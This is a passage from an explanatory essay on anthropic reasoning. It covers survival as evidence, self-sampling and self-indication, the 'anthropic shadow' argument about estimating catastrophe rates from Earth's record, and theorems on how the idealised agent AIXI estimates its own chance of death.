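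They also claim to have answered Neal's objection about reference classes. Enlarging the class from Wales and the United States to the whole world multiplies the likelihood by another unknown proportion, but it doesn't reverse the evidence Alice's birthplace gives about the original proportion. But a class can be too small. If Alice wants to know what share of the British are Welsh, she must imagine that she might have been any British person. Similarly, someone asking what share of a population survived must use a class that includes the people who died. This rules out the reference class that a defender of taking survival as given would most like to use.

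Brewer and colleagues' work on the origin of life also clarifies Weisberg's point about background information. Life began on Earth roughly half a billion years after the planet formed, and earlier researchers had used different likelihoods to infer from this how easily life arises. Brewer and colleagues show that these likelihoods are compatible. One applies when the prior already accounts for the Earth's present age, while another treats that age as data. Either is correct as long as each fact is counted once.

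The machine may likewise treat its survival as background information, provided its prior already reflects that survival. But its 50 per cent prior comes from the mixture of valves in the original batch, before any had exploded. If it takes its survival as given and keeps that prior, it never accounts for having survived.

### Testing the update with bets

One way to avoid the dispute about background knowledge is to ask what the machine would tell its later self to do. Suppose that, before the first opening, it writes instructions for a bet it will be offered if it survives forty openings. A ticket costs 30p and pays a friend of the machine £1 if an engineer later finds that the valve was faulty. The machine cares about the friend's money whether or not it is still running when the engineer comes.

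Out of a thousand such machines, about 507 will reach the bet, and only about seven of those will have faulty valves. If they all buy, they will spend £152 and their friends will receive about £7. A machine that starts from even odds can calculate this in advance, so it will write "do not buy". But if it then takes its survival as given, it will still believe at the fortieth opening that a fault is 50 per cent likely, and will think 30p a good price. It would then be breaking an instruction it had good reason to write, even though it had foreseen everything that happened.

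This shows that refusing to update is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent who plans to reason that way would do better by its own standards to plan otherwise. The argument does not depend on money. Suppose the explosion leaves the machine in existence but permanently unable to act, with the same consequences for everything it cares about. Its best plan is the same as before, because a machine that cannot act affects the world exactly as much as one that no longer exists. But in this version the machine exists whatever happens, so it has no filter to correct for.

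The bet must either be about the valve or pay someone who will outlive the machine. A machine that values only what it can collect itself would refuse any bet that pays only if it is destroyed, however likely it thought that was, so we could learn nothing about its beliefs from the refusal.

Defenders of taking survival as given reply with the example of a deadly game. Suppose a player may leave a game of Russian roulette after any round, and the number of bullets is unknown but fixed. If playing was worth the risk in the first round, it is still worth it in the second, because surviving can only have made the gun look safer. Otherwise, the player never begins and gets no evidence. These defenders conclude that survival gives a player inside the game no usable information, because the update never changes what the player does.

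The reply is right about that game, but it wrongly concludes that no update happens because the update makes no difference to the choice. A player who has survived a hundred rounds and one who is about to start may both choose to play, yet they may be willing to pay very different sums for a bulletproof helmet. The update can also change the choice when the early rounds are compulsory. Suppose the machine is offered one optional opening, which gains 1 unit if it is quiet and loses 30 if the valve explodes. At the start the danger is 5 per cent, so the opening is worth −0.55 on average and the machine should decline. If the machine is first made to carry out ten openings and survives, the danger falls to 2.6 per cent and the same offer is worth about +0.2, so it should accept, but a machine that takes its survival as given would still decline.

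Compulsory rounds are closer to the real problem than voluntary ones, since species don't choose whether to face asteroids. But the planning argument alone does not cover humanity's case. The machine could write instructions because it existed before the danger began, whereas humanity had no earlier self to plan how it should reason if it evolved. Thomas's comparison with Jill is meant to cover that case.

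### One world or many

The other way to resist the bet is to change the number of bettors. In the example where each factory kept building to a single design until one machine got through, every factory ends with exactly one survivor, and half of those survivors have the faulty design. If the survivors from a thousand factories all buy the 30p ticket, they spend £300 in total and receive £500, so "buy" is now the better instruction.

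Self-indication explains the change while keeping the update. For a run of fifty openings, the faulty design requires an average of 194 machines and the sound design requires one. A machine in such a factory should therefore start with odds of 194 to 1 in favour of a fault, because the faulty design produces that many more machines. Fifty quiet openings then bring the odds back to even. The same starting odds made counting survival equivalent to taking it as given, and here they follow from the number of machines. Self-sampling from all the machines built puts the probability of a fault at only 2.7 per cent after the same fifty openings, compared with 50 per cent under self-indication.

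The forum essay *against anthropic shadow* makes a corresponding distinction about the universe. A survivor of Russian roulette may infer that he probably picked up the safer gun, "at least in the one world case", but an observer's existence can explain away fine-tuning only if many worlds really exist. The number of worlds matters because a high risk makes it unlikely that anybody in a single world will be around to ask the question, but with enough worlds somebody will be, whatever the risk.

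Extending the cold-war example shows how much this matters. Suppose very many inhabited worlds each go through a cold war, all with the same level of risk. For every hundred worlds, a hundred billion people live before the wars. One billion live after them if the risk is high, and ninety billion if it is low. The table gives the probability of high risk, starting from a prior of 50 per cent, for someone who finds herself living after a war.

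| Set-up | Self-sampling from everyone | Self-sampling from survivors only | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Very many worlds with a shared level of risk | 2.0% | 50% | 1.1% |

Survival is uninformative in only one of these six cases. That case requires many worlds and a reference class that leaves out everybody who lived before the wars. Brewer and colleagues would reject that reference class as too small for the question.

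Even with that narrow class, the person updates when there is only one world. She treats herself as drawn from the outcomes that contain a survivor, and low risk accounts for ninety times as much of their probability as high risk does. To stay at 50 per cent, she would have to discard the fatal outcomes separately under each hypothesis and then restore the original odds between the hypotheses. Taking survival as given means doing exactly this, and neither self-sampling nor self-indication calls for it in a single world.

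Tegmark and Bostrom's claim about the Earth belongs in the second row, because it concerns how often a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised, and there may be a great many neighbourhoods. If sterilising events strike at random once every thousand years on average, a neighbourhood's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is about one in 10 to the power of two million. An infinite universe would still contain survivors. But if there were far fewer than 10 to the power of two million neighbourhoods, almost certainly none would survive, and the Earth's survival would be overwhelming evidence against that rate of sterilisation.

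## What a universal learner comes to believe about its own death

AIXI by definition counts its survival as evidence, because the probability that a hypothesis assigns to AIXI's percepts includes the chance that each percept arrived at all. Martin and colleagues worked out the long-run consequences.

### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), gives a small example of the kind of probability assignment that AIXI uses. A source prints 0s and 1s. Its output has probability 0.6 of beginning with 010, 0.3 of beginning with 0100, and 0.1 of beginning with 0101. The two longer beginnings account for only 0.4 of the 0.6, and one can read the remaining 0.2 as the chance that the source prints 010 and then nothing more. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may fall short in this way, and a measure is one that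 never does.

AIXI needs semimeasures because its hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop producing output, either by halting or by getting stuck in a loop. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can pick out the programs that never stop, so AIXI's mixture of hypotheses has to include the ones that do. The mixture has a shortfall after every possible history because, for each history, some program stops at exactly that point.

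The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) informally describes a missing percept as the environment ending, but none of its proofs depend on that description. Martin and colleagues take the description literally and treat the shortfall as the chance of death, so the shortfall in AIXI's mixture is AIXI's estimate of that chance.

The missing probability can also be assigned to an extra symbol outside the normal alphabet, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does, so that the total is one again. Martin and colleagues replace death with an inescapable state in which the agent receives the same percept and a reward of zero forever. They prove that each policy's value is the same in both versions, which also means that an agent whose rewards are all negative will seek death. This equivalence applies to the value of actions, not to learning. An agent that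 received a death percept could update on it, but too late for the update to be useful.

### The deathless twin of an environment

Normalisation removes the shortfall by dividing the probability of each percept, at each step, by the total probability that some percept arrives. In Campbell's example, the symbol after 010 is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/6, and with probability 1/3 there is no next symbol. Normalisation raises the first two probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4. Normalising a dangerous environment μ produces μ_norm, an environment in which percepts have the same relative probabilities at each step but the agent never dies.

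The twin of a faulty valve is not a sound valve. It has the same 60 per cent chance of hissing in the listening test as a faulty valve, against 20 per cent for a sound one, but it never explodes. A hiss is therefore no evidence for a faulty valve over its twin. If h is the hazard under μ at some step, then for every percept e that might arrive,

μ(e) = (1 − h) × μ_norm(e).

The factor 1 − h is the same for every percept, so nothing the agent sees, even another machine exploding, can move these odds in favour of the danger.

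Ray Solomonoff, who devised the predictive half of AIXI, proposed normalising the mixture as a whole. The weights of the hypotheses then still reflect past survival, and only the forecast for the next step assumes that the agent survives it. Suppose the machine with the gas valve starts at even odds and makes forty quiet openings before it first listens to the valve. If it normalises the mixture, it puts the probability of a fault at 1.5 per cent, so it expects a hiss with probability 20.6 per cent. If it had normalised each hypothesis separately before updating, it would have taken its survival as given, so it would still be at even odds and would expect a hiss with probability 40 per cent.

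### In a safe environment

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if no action in it ever carries a risk of death. Their Theorem 9 shows that in any computable safe environment, AIXI's estimate of the hazard goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

The proof starts from the standard result that a universal mixture's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones, because the mixture gives the true environment positive weight. Since there are finitely many possible percepts and their true probabilities add up to one, the amount by which the mixture's probabilities fall short of one must shrink to zero. This shortfall never reaches zero, because there are always some programs that stop at the next step.

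### In a risky environment

Theorem 10 shows that the odds of a true, risky environment against its twin never rise, whatever the history. By Bayes' rule, each survived step multiplies the odds by 1 − h, which leaves them unchanged if the step carries no risk.

Suppose the machine's valve has a seal that wears. The hazard is 1 per cent at the first opening and rises by one percentage point at each further opening, up to a ceiling of 50 per cent. A gauge shows the seal getting thinner. In the twin, the gauge gives the same readings but the seal never fails. The machine starts by assigning the two cases equal probability.

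| Openings survived | True danger of the next opening | Odds of the risky environment against its twin | Machine's estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.86 to 1 | 2.8% |
| 11 | 12% | 0.50 to 1 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 21% | 0.10 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 31% | 0.005 to 1 | 0.17% |

The odds on the risky hypothesis fall at every opening, but the estimated danger rises at first, because the hazard under that hypothesis grows faster than the machine's belief in it shrinks. The estimate peaks at about 4 per cent after eleven openings. After thirty, the machine estimates that the next opening has about a one in 600 chance of destroying it, when the true chance is nearly one in three.

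Only about one such machine in 180 survives thirty openings, and a survivor's odds on the true environment have fallen by the same factor. More generally, an agent in the true environment has at most a 1/R chance of ever being alive with its odds on that environment reduced by a factor of R or more, so the more misled a survivor is, the less likely it was to survive.

AIXI's prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so AIXI does not usually start at even odds between μ and its twin. The twin can be described as "take μ and normalise it", so its shortest description is at most a fixed number of bits longer than that of μ. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the prior odds of μ, the dangerous environment, against the twin are at most 2^100 to 1. With a constant 10 per cent risk of death per step, surviving about 658 steps would bring odds of 2^100 to 1 down to even, but an agent's chance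 of surviving that long is about one in 2^100.

Theorem 10 allows AIXI to expect its own death. Campbell cites an example from the information theorist C. S. Wallace, in which a process describes the stable isotopes of the elements in order of atomic weight and stops after the last one, lead-208. Someone who has seen enough of the output should be able to predict where it will stop. If AIXI's percepts came from such a process, every step before lead-208 would be free of risk, so surviving those steps would not change the odds between the process and its twin. If AIXI's prior favoured a list that stops over one that continues with something else, AIXI could still expect to die when it reached the last isotope.

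### Why the estimate goes to zero anyway

By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of the hazard goes to zero in a risky environment too. The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable, which means that its twin is also computable and so belongs to AIXI's class of hypotheses. As in Theorem 9, the result holds for any fixed sequence of actions.

The proof sums the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's over an endless history. If the twin generates the history, the expected sum is at most K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the twin's shortest description. The true environment never gives a history more probability than the twin does, so weighting histories by their true probabilities can't raise the expected sum. Because the sum is finite, the differences shrink to zero and AIXI's predictions approach the twin's. The twin's predictions add up to one, so AIXI's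 shortfall from one also shrinks to zero.

How fast this happens is easiest to see when the twin allows only one history, such as an endless log of quiet openings. The mixture must give that whole history at least the twin's prior weight, so the product of the agent's estimated survival chances over all steps is at least that weight. If the twin's weight is one half, the estimated dangers over an endless life add up to at most ln 2, or 0.69. For the two-hypothesis valve, they add up to about 0.68. If the twin's shortest description is 100 bits long, the total is at most 69.3, so AIXI's estimate of the danger can exceed 1 per cent on fewer than 7,000 steps in total.

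Martin and colleagues restrict Theorem 11 to AIXI's own prior because their bound uses the length of the twin's description. But the argument about the single log only requires the twin to have positive weight, so the machine with two hypotheses behaves the same way.

The conclusion can fail if the class contains neither the twin nor another safe environment, because the estimate cannot go below the lowest hazard that the prior allows. Martin and colleagues regard the assumption that the twin is in the class as mild for AIXI, whose class contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. The assumption could fail if the true environment can be approximated but not computed. Normalising divides by a total that also rises as the approximation improves, so the result can go down as well as up, and the twin may fall outside the class.

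### What "with probability 1" covers

Theorem 11 holds "with μ-probability 1", where μ is the risky environment. A risky environment produces finite histories as well as infinite ones, so this probability must be defined over both. Wyeth and Hutter show that any semimeasure whose total probability is one corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together. Under that distribution, the probability of a finite history is the chance that exactly that history occurs and then nothing follows. In one of their examples, a source stops at once with probability one half, and otherwise prints random digits for ever.

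The limit in Theorem 11 only makes sense for infinite histories, so the theorem must mean that the infinite histories on which AIXI's estimate does not go to zero have a total probability of zero. But if the hazard is a constant 10 per cent, all infinite histories together have a probability of zero. The theorem is then vacuously true, and a theorem that the estimate goes to one would be true for the same reason.

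The proof has the same weakness. With a constant hazard of 10 per cent, the true environment gives successive steps weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. If the only possible percept is a quiet opening, the squared difference at each step is at most 1. The weighted total is therefore at most 10 whatever the agent believes, so even an agent that remained certain it was about to die would pass the test.

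*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) makes the general point that convergence with probability 1 holds for "most" sequences but implies nothing about a particular sequence of probability zero.

The theorem applies non-trivially if the environment leaves some chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the hazards at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The agent then has an even chance of never dying. But if it survives, its true hazard goes to zero along with its estimate, so the estimate is correct in the limit. The same holds in general because almost every agent that survives for ever faces hazards with a finite total, and such hazards must go to zero. Theorem 11 therefore never implies a positive probability of an error that persists in the limit, provided the histories come from the true environment.

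The result does describe an error when the histories are drawn from the twin instead, and the first part of the proof establishes this version. If percepts keep arriving as the twin predicts, AIXI's estimate goes to zero with probability 1, even if the hazard under μ stays at 10 per cent throughout. No agent in the real environment lives through the whole of such a history, but the survivors at any given time have lived through the beginning of one. The finite calculations are more informative about these survivors than the limit is, because they give both how far the estimate has fallen and how few agents are left.

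Those survivors are not always typical of the twin. Suppose a light shows red or green with equal probability, and the agent then faces a 90 per cent chance of death after red and none after green. Half of all histories in the twin begin with red, but only one in eleven of the agents that survive saw red. Normalising removes death one step at a time, whereas keeping only the histories that never end also gives more weight to earlier events that made survival likely.

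This second way of removing death appears in AIXI's original definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that Hutter's first formula for the value of a policy counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the agent's life, while another gives one tiny reward followed by an endless life with no more rewards. The original formula gives the second action a higher value, although the first has the higher expected reward. The later formula also counts rewards that the agent collects before it dies, so it gives the first action a higher value. The two formulas agree whenever the environment is certain to continue.

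In *Randomness and Semi-measures*, Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2013) asked what a typical infinite output looks like for a procedure that may stop. The standard answer covers only procedures that run forever with probability 1. For the others, they tested several definitions, including some that trim the semimeasure back to its infinite outputs, but none was clearly the best. So there is no agreed account of what a typical immortal survivor would see.

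Campbell argues against normalising and seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Theorem 11. He proposes treating a stop as a third possible outcome beside 0 and 1. The original mixture then gives enough weight to every computable source, including those that can stop, for its predictions to converge to the true probabilities. But his observer is watching a box that prints on a tape, and can see the tape stay blank. If the box has a constant chance of stopping, it almost certainly will stop, and the observer will then correctly predict more blank tape. Like the engineer looking at the wreckage, this observer sees the stop from outside. An agent inside the box would never receive the blank symbol, so it could not use it to correct its predictions.

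### The cliff

Both convergence theorems concern only the actions that AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at the top of a cliff. The agent is certain to survive if it stays put, receiving the same percept each time, and certain to die if it jumps. Staying put has the same result in the twin. Normalisation leaves the result of jumping in the twin undefined, because it would require dividing zero by zero, so one must add a rule, for example that the agent lands unharmed and carries on as before.

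Suppose the agent's prior odds are 3 to 1 that the cliff is deadly rather than harmless. The agent counts its survival as evidence at every step, but after a million steps at the top the odds are still 3 to 1, because every percept had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. It estimates its risk of death as zero if it stays and 75 per cent if it jumps.

According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI will never jump off the cliff. This holds only if the agent initially assigns a high enough probability to the jump being harmful. If it assigned a high probability to the jump being harmless and expected a large reward at the bottom, it would jump.

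The fear can also fade without a jump if the prior connects the cliff with other dangers. Suppose the agent walks along a path near the edge. It gives a 60 per cent probability to a world in which each step on the path has a 1 per cent chance of killing it and the cliff is deadly, 20 per cent to a world in which the path is safe and the cliff is deadly, and 20 per cent to a world in which nothing is deadly. At the start, it is 80 per cent sure that jumping would kill it. After it survives 500 steps on the path, that probability falls to 50.5 per cent. More steps cannot bring it below 50 per cent, because the path is safe in both the second and third worlds, so surviving on it never changes their relative odds.

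Martin and colleagues distinguish between believing that one will live for ever and believing that one is immortal. An agent that believes it will live for ever expects to survive on its current course of action. An agent that believes it is immortal expects to survive whatever it does. The agent at the top of the cliff can hold the first belief without the second. According to them, AIXI becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risks and surviving.

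An agent's estimated hazard can go to zero while the agent remains certain that it will die eventually, as happens with Laplace's uniform prior. AIXI can come to believe that it will live for ever because its hypotheses include the twin, in which it never dies. If percepts keep arriving as the twin predicts, the probability AIXI assigns to surviving for ever on its present course approaches one.

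### The shortfall as ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the shortfall in AIXI's predictions as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of that work, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to danger. An agent can also expect destruction without any shortfall, as when a robot predicts that after a fall its camera will send only black frames forever.

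Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting the shortfall as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops has failed to make a prediction, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. After 010 in the earlier example, the probability that the next symbol is 0 then lies somewhere between 1/2 and 5/6. Interpreting the shortfall as the chance of death gives 1/2, with a 1/3 chance that nothing follows. Normalisation gives 3/4.

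An agent with a range of probabilities needs a decision rule. Wyeth and Hutter consider evaluating each policy by the worst case within the range, though they do not think ignorance alone justifies such pessimism. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death. The agent then acts the same way under both readings, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which one is right. The readings can lead to different actions when every percept brings a positive reward, as in their example of the risky action that gives a reward of 2.

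Theorems 9 and 11 support conclusions about death only if the shortfall represents death. The mathematics holds either way, but if the shortfall represents ignorance, the theorems show only that programs which stop making predictions lose their influence on AIXI's forecasts. The shortfall could then vanish even if AIXI expected something to destroy its body tomorrow.

Theorem 10 depends less on which reading is chosen, because its factor of 1 − h comes from Bayes' rule and does not need semimeasures. The results for the valve, the worn seal and the cliff therefore hold under either reading, as long as the agent's hypotheses describe the danger explicitly.

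## Estimating risk from a record of disasters that were survived

The machine's log can contain only quiet openings, but the Earth's record also includes craters and the remains of enormous eruptions, left by events that might have wiped out our ancestors but did not. According to the anthropic shadow argument, we underestimate the rate of such events if we count them and divide by the length of the record, because planets that suffered more of them mostly have nobody left to count them.

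### The model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, set out the argument with two probabilities. P is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in a given period, and Q is the chance that observers, or the species that will lead to them, survive it. Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of occurring in each million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and that humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

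Imagine a thousand planets going through one such period. Eruptions occur on 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and 50 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, a planet avoids an eruption with probability 1 − P and survives one with probability PQ, so the expected frequency of eruptions in the survivors' records is

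PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true chance of an eruption, one half, is 5.5 times this frequency. The same holds over many periods, because survivors must live through each one. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already given the formula and the factor of 5.5.

The true chance exceeds the expected frequency by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. When catastrophes are rare, this factor is close to its upper limit of 1/Q, so how far the frequency can understate the risk depends mainly on how deadly the events are. If observers survive nine events in ten, the factor is at most 1.11. If they survive one in a thousand, it can approach a thousand. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

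### Real hazards and events that nobody survives

Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the shadow lowers estimates for a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if it is uncertain enough, and if we know its frequency mostly from traces on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares. They do not calculate a corrected rate for any of these hazards. The factor of 5.5 comes from the invented example, and they write that accurate corrections would require more complex and realistic models.

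They do offer a possible illustration from real data. Large recent craters are missing from their plot of the Earth's known craters by size and age. They point out that nobody could find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented anyone from being here to look. They argue that the absence of these traces does not show that the chance of such an impact is negligible.

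For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Their main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle collider could trigger it. Cosmic rays with far more energy than colliders can produce have been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, so they took the survival of both bodies as a sign that colliders were safe. Ćirković and colleagues object that we would find the Earth and Moon intact however dangerous such collisions were. They make the same objection to a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider. But they accept Hut and Rees's separate point that any conceivable collider would produce far fewer dangerous collisions than nature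 does.

### The likelihood of a whole record

Thomas agrees that survivors' records contain fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but denies that survivors should therefore raise their estimates. He argues that long survival is evidence that the rate is low, while the observed frequency, given that survival, is evidence that the rate is higher than observed. When both are taken into account, the best estimate is close to the observed frequency.

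Suppose a planet's record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, and its inhabitants know that Q is 0.1. The observed frequency is 1/11, which is the average that survivors would find if P were one half. Should the inhabitants conclude that P is about 1/11 or about one half?

Any particular sequence with two eruptions and twenty quiet periods has probability P² × (1 − P)^20. There are 231 such sequences, and observers survive both eruptions with probability Q². The likelihood of the whole record is therefore

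231 × P² × (1 − P)^20 × Q².

Without the last factor, this is the probability of getting two heads in 22 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The last factor is 0.01 whatever P is, so it does not affect comparisons between values of P. The likelihood is highest at P = 2/22, as it would be for the coin.

The table splits this calculation into two steps, starting with a million planets at each of four rates.

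| Chance of an eruption per period | Planets still inhabited after 22 periods | Inhabited planets with exactly two eruptions | Share of inhabited planets with exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 670,600 | 617 | 0.09% |
| 1/11 (9.1%) | 152,900 | 2,838 | 1.9% |
| 25% | 3,670 | 458 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.55 | 28% |

Fewer planets are inhabited as the rate rises, so survival is evidence of a low rate. Among inhabited planets, however, the share with exactly two eruptions rises with the rate over this range, so for someone who already knows that the planet survived, finding two eruptions is evidence of a higher rate. The number of inhabited planets with exactly two eruptions is highest at a rate of 1/11.

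The inhabitants can compare a rate of 1/11 with a rate of 1/2 by multiplying the odds from the two steps. Survival favours the lower rate by about 78,800 to 1. The two eruptions, given survival, favour the higher rate by 15.3 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by about 5,150 to 1, exactly the odds that two heads in 22 tosses would give.

The chance of surviving the whole record, (1 − P + PQ)^22, cancels because the first step multiplies by it and the second divides by it. The record is still informative. If it were twice as long, with four eruptions in 44 periods, survival would favour the lower rate by about 6.2 billion to 1, and the eruptions, given survival, would favour the higher rate by 234 to 1. The combined odds would be about 26.5 million to 1 for the lower rate.

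An inhabitant who takes survival as given uses only the second step. If f is the observed frequency, the rate that fits best is then

f / (Q + (1 − Q)f),

which for f = 1/11 is one half. This is the shadow correction, and it is 5.5 times the observed frequency. For the machine with the quiet log, taking survival as given left the probability of a fault at its prior. Here it raises the estimated rate, because survivors' records differ in how many eruptions they contain.

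Ćirković and colleagues give the same likelihood in a more general version of their model, for a series of N possible disasters. With separate uniform priors over the chance of a disaster and the chance that a disaster is fatal, the part of their formula for how often disasters occur is the same as for an ordinary coin. For two disasters in 22 opportunities, it gives a most probable rate of 1/11 and an average of 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. Neither figure includes the factor of 5.5.

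### Two questions about survivors

If the true rate is one half, survivors' observed frequencies will indeed be too low by a factor of 5.5 on average. But the inhabitants of a planet with two recorded eruptions have a different problem, because they know the record and want to know the rate.

Across all four rows of the table, about 3,914 planets have exactly two eruptions. Of these, 2,838 have a true rate of 1/11 and, on average, fewer than one has a rate of one half. The average true rate for all 3,914 is 9.8 per cent, slightly above the 9.1 per cent in their records. An inhabitant who multiplied the observed frequency by 5.5 would be badly wrong on almost all of these planets.

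A simulation can mislead if the programmer uses it to answer the first question instead of the second. If the programmer fixes P at one half, simulates many planets and looks only at the survivors, their records will understate P, as the formula predicts. To find out what a survivor should believe, the programmer has to draw P from the prior for each planet, then compare the values of P among all the planets with the same record.

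Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. A negative medical test can be strong evidence against a disease and still leave it probable, if the patient was very likely to have it beforehand. The planet's inhabitants know before they examine any rocks that life has survived 22 periods, which makes a high eruption rate very improbable. Finding two eruptions then raises their estimate of the rate from that low starting point.

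Suppose a geologist learns the facts in the opposite order, first counting two eruptions and estimating P from them, then learning that neither was fatal. The chance that two eruptions would both be nonfatal was one in a hundred whatever P was, so the geologist has no reason to change the estimate. Both orders must lead to the same estimate, since the evidence is the same.

One critic of the anthropic shadow illustrates this with an example in which nobody dies. Each catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after many periods will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their past than expected from P, and the same formula gives the shortfall. But they shouldn't multiply their observed frequency by 5.5. Once they have counted the catastrophes, they learn nothing more about P from the colour of the sky, because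 the rate affects the sky only through the number of catastrophes.

The formula is not enough to justify the correction, because it applies equally to the blue sky. People could have lived under a green sky, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction, and a defender of the correction has to explain why that difference matters. Thomas used the comparison with the Martian observer Jill to argue that it doesn't.

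The correction can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose one of two neighbouring planets has an eruption rate of 1/11 and the other a rate of 1/2, and each is equally likely to be the safer one. The inhabitants of one planet find two eruptions in their 22 periods and have no record from the other. If they apply the correction, they will think the odds are 15.3 to 1 that they live on the more dangerous planet, and will want to move. But about 5,150 out of every 5,151 groups with this record are already on the safer one. For nearly all of those who moved, the chance of extinction per period would rise from 8 per cent to 45 per cent.

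### Missing traces and useful catastrophes

The cancellation works only if P affects survival solely through events the survivors can count. Erosion and other processes destroy some of the evidence, so real records do not fully meet this condition. Ćirković and colleagues say that the anthropic shadow adds to these losses and that estimates need correcting for both.

In the eruption model, however, the two effects act in opposite directions. Suppose that half of all eruptions leave no trace, and the inhabitants again find traces of two eruptions in 22 periods. If eruptions were harmless, the best estimate of P would be twice the observed frequency, or 18.2 per cent. But an untraced eruption would have had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, so survivors should expect few of them in their past. A period with no trace has probability 1 − P + 0.05P, where 0.05P is the chance of an untraced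 eruption that observers survived. The likelihood is then highest at P = 9.6 per cent, so accounting for survival lowers the estimate.

Catastrophes can also help to produce observers. In the 2007 paper, Ćirković considers the asteroid that struck Chicxulub about 65 million years ago and is linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs. A much smaller impact might not have opened the way for humans, and a much larger one might have destroyed their ancestors too. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, that complex life is very uncommon, argue from such cases that observers need an unusually well-balanced history of catastrophes. Ćirković replies that any observers would find that their own planet's history had been suitable, even if catastrophes were typically more or less frequent elsewhere.

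If the record is complete, this kind of selection does not affect the narrower task of estimating the Earth's own catastrophe rate. The likelihood is the chance of the recorded events at a given rate, multiplied by the chance that those events lead to observers. The second factor can rise or fall with the number of catastrophes, but for a given set of events it is the same at every rate, so it cancels. It would not cancel if the rate also affected the emergence of observers through events that left no trace.

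### Records that contain no events

If every eruption is fatal, every survivor has a record without eruptions, like the machine's quiet log. Someone who takes survival as given therefore learns nothing about the eruption rate from the record, which is why Ćirković and colleagues have no confidence in historical estimates for such events. Thomas counts survival as evidence, so on that view a long record makes a low rate probable. By Thomas's reasoning, Hut and Rees were right to treat the Earth's survival as some evidence that vacuum decay is rare.

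Thomas agrees that an observed frequency of zero probably underestimates the true rate, because no rate can be lower than zero. But the same is true of a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row. Its chance of heads is probably small but may well be more than zero, and we can conclude this without a theory of observers.

The same reasoning explains the missing craters. If 100-kilometre asteroids struck once every hundred million years on average, there would be a 99 per cent chance of no impact in any particular million years. Finding no such crater from the last million years is therefore very weak evidence against that rate, and it would be just as weak for an astronomer on Mars. Ćirković and colleagues are right that the absence of craters does not show the danger to be negligible, but the shortness of the period is enough to explain why.

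If people can survive a type of disaster, its absence from the record can be evidence that it is rare, even for someone who accepts the anthropic shadow. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum essay, credits Michael Vassar with this point about nuclear war. Such a war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so if civilisations like ours usually had one, we should expect to find traces of mass death from an earlier war. In the eruption model, with a rate of one half per period, only 12 per cent of surviving planets would have 22-period records without an eruption, even if the chance of surviving each eruption were just one in ten.

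### What a defender can still hold

Thomas's paper appears to have drawn no published reply in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 work by Brewer and colleagues does not respond to it, but a survivor who follows their rule cannot simply treat its own survival as certain in advance.

A defender of the shadow can appeal to the one version of the cold-war example in which survival was uninformative. That version assumes that a great many planets share the same unknown eruption rate, and that the survivor reasons as if drawn at random only from people at the same stage of their planet's history, here after 22 periods. The correct likelihood is then the share of inhabited planets with two eruptions, which favours a rate of one half over 1/11 by 15.3 to 1.

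This result depends heavily on the group from which the survivor assumes it was drawn at random. If every period has the same number of people and the group is everyone who ever lives on any of the planets, the odds favour the lower rate again, by about 560 to 1. Thomas's calculation gave 5,150 to 1, but the reduction is far too small to support the shadow correction. A defender of the correction would need to explain why the group should leave out people who lived earlier. "The same stage" is also unclear for other planets, because it could mean the same time since the planet formed, since life began or since its inhabitants developed language.

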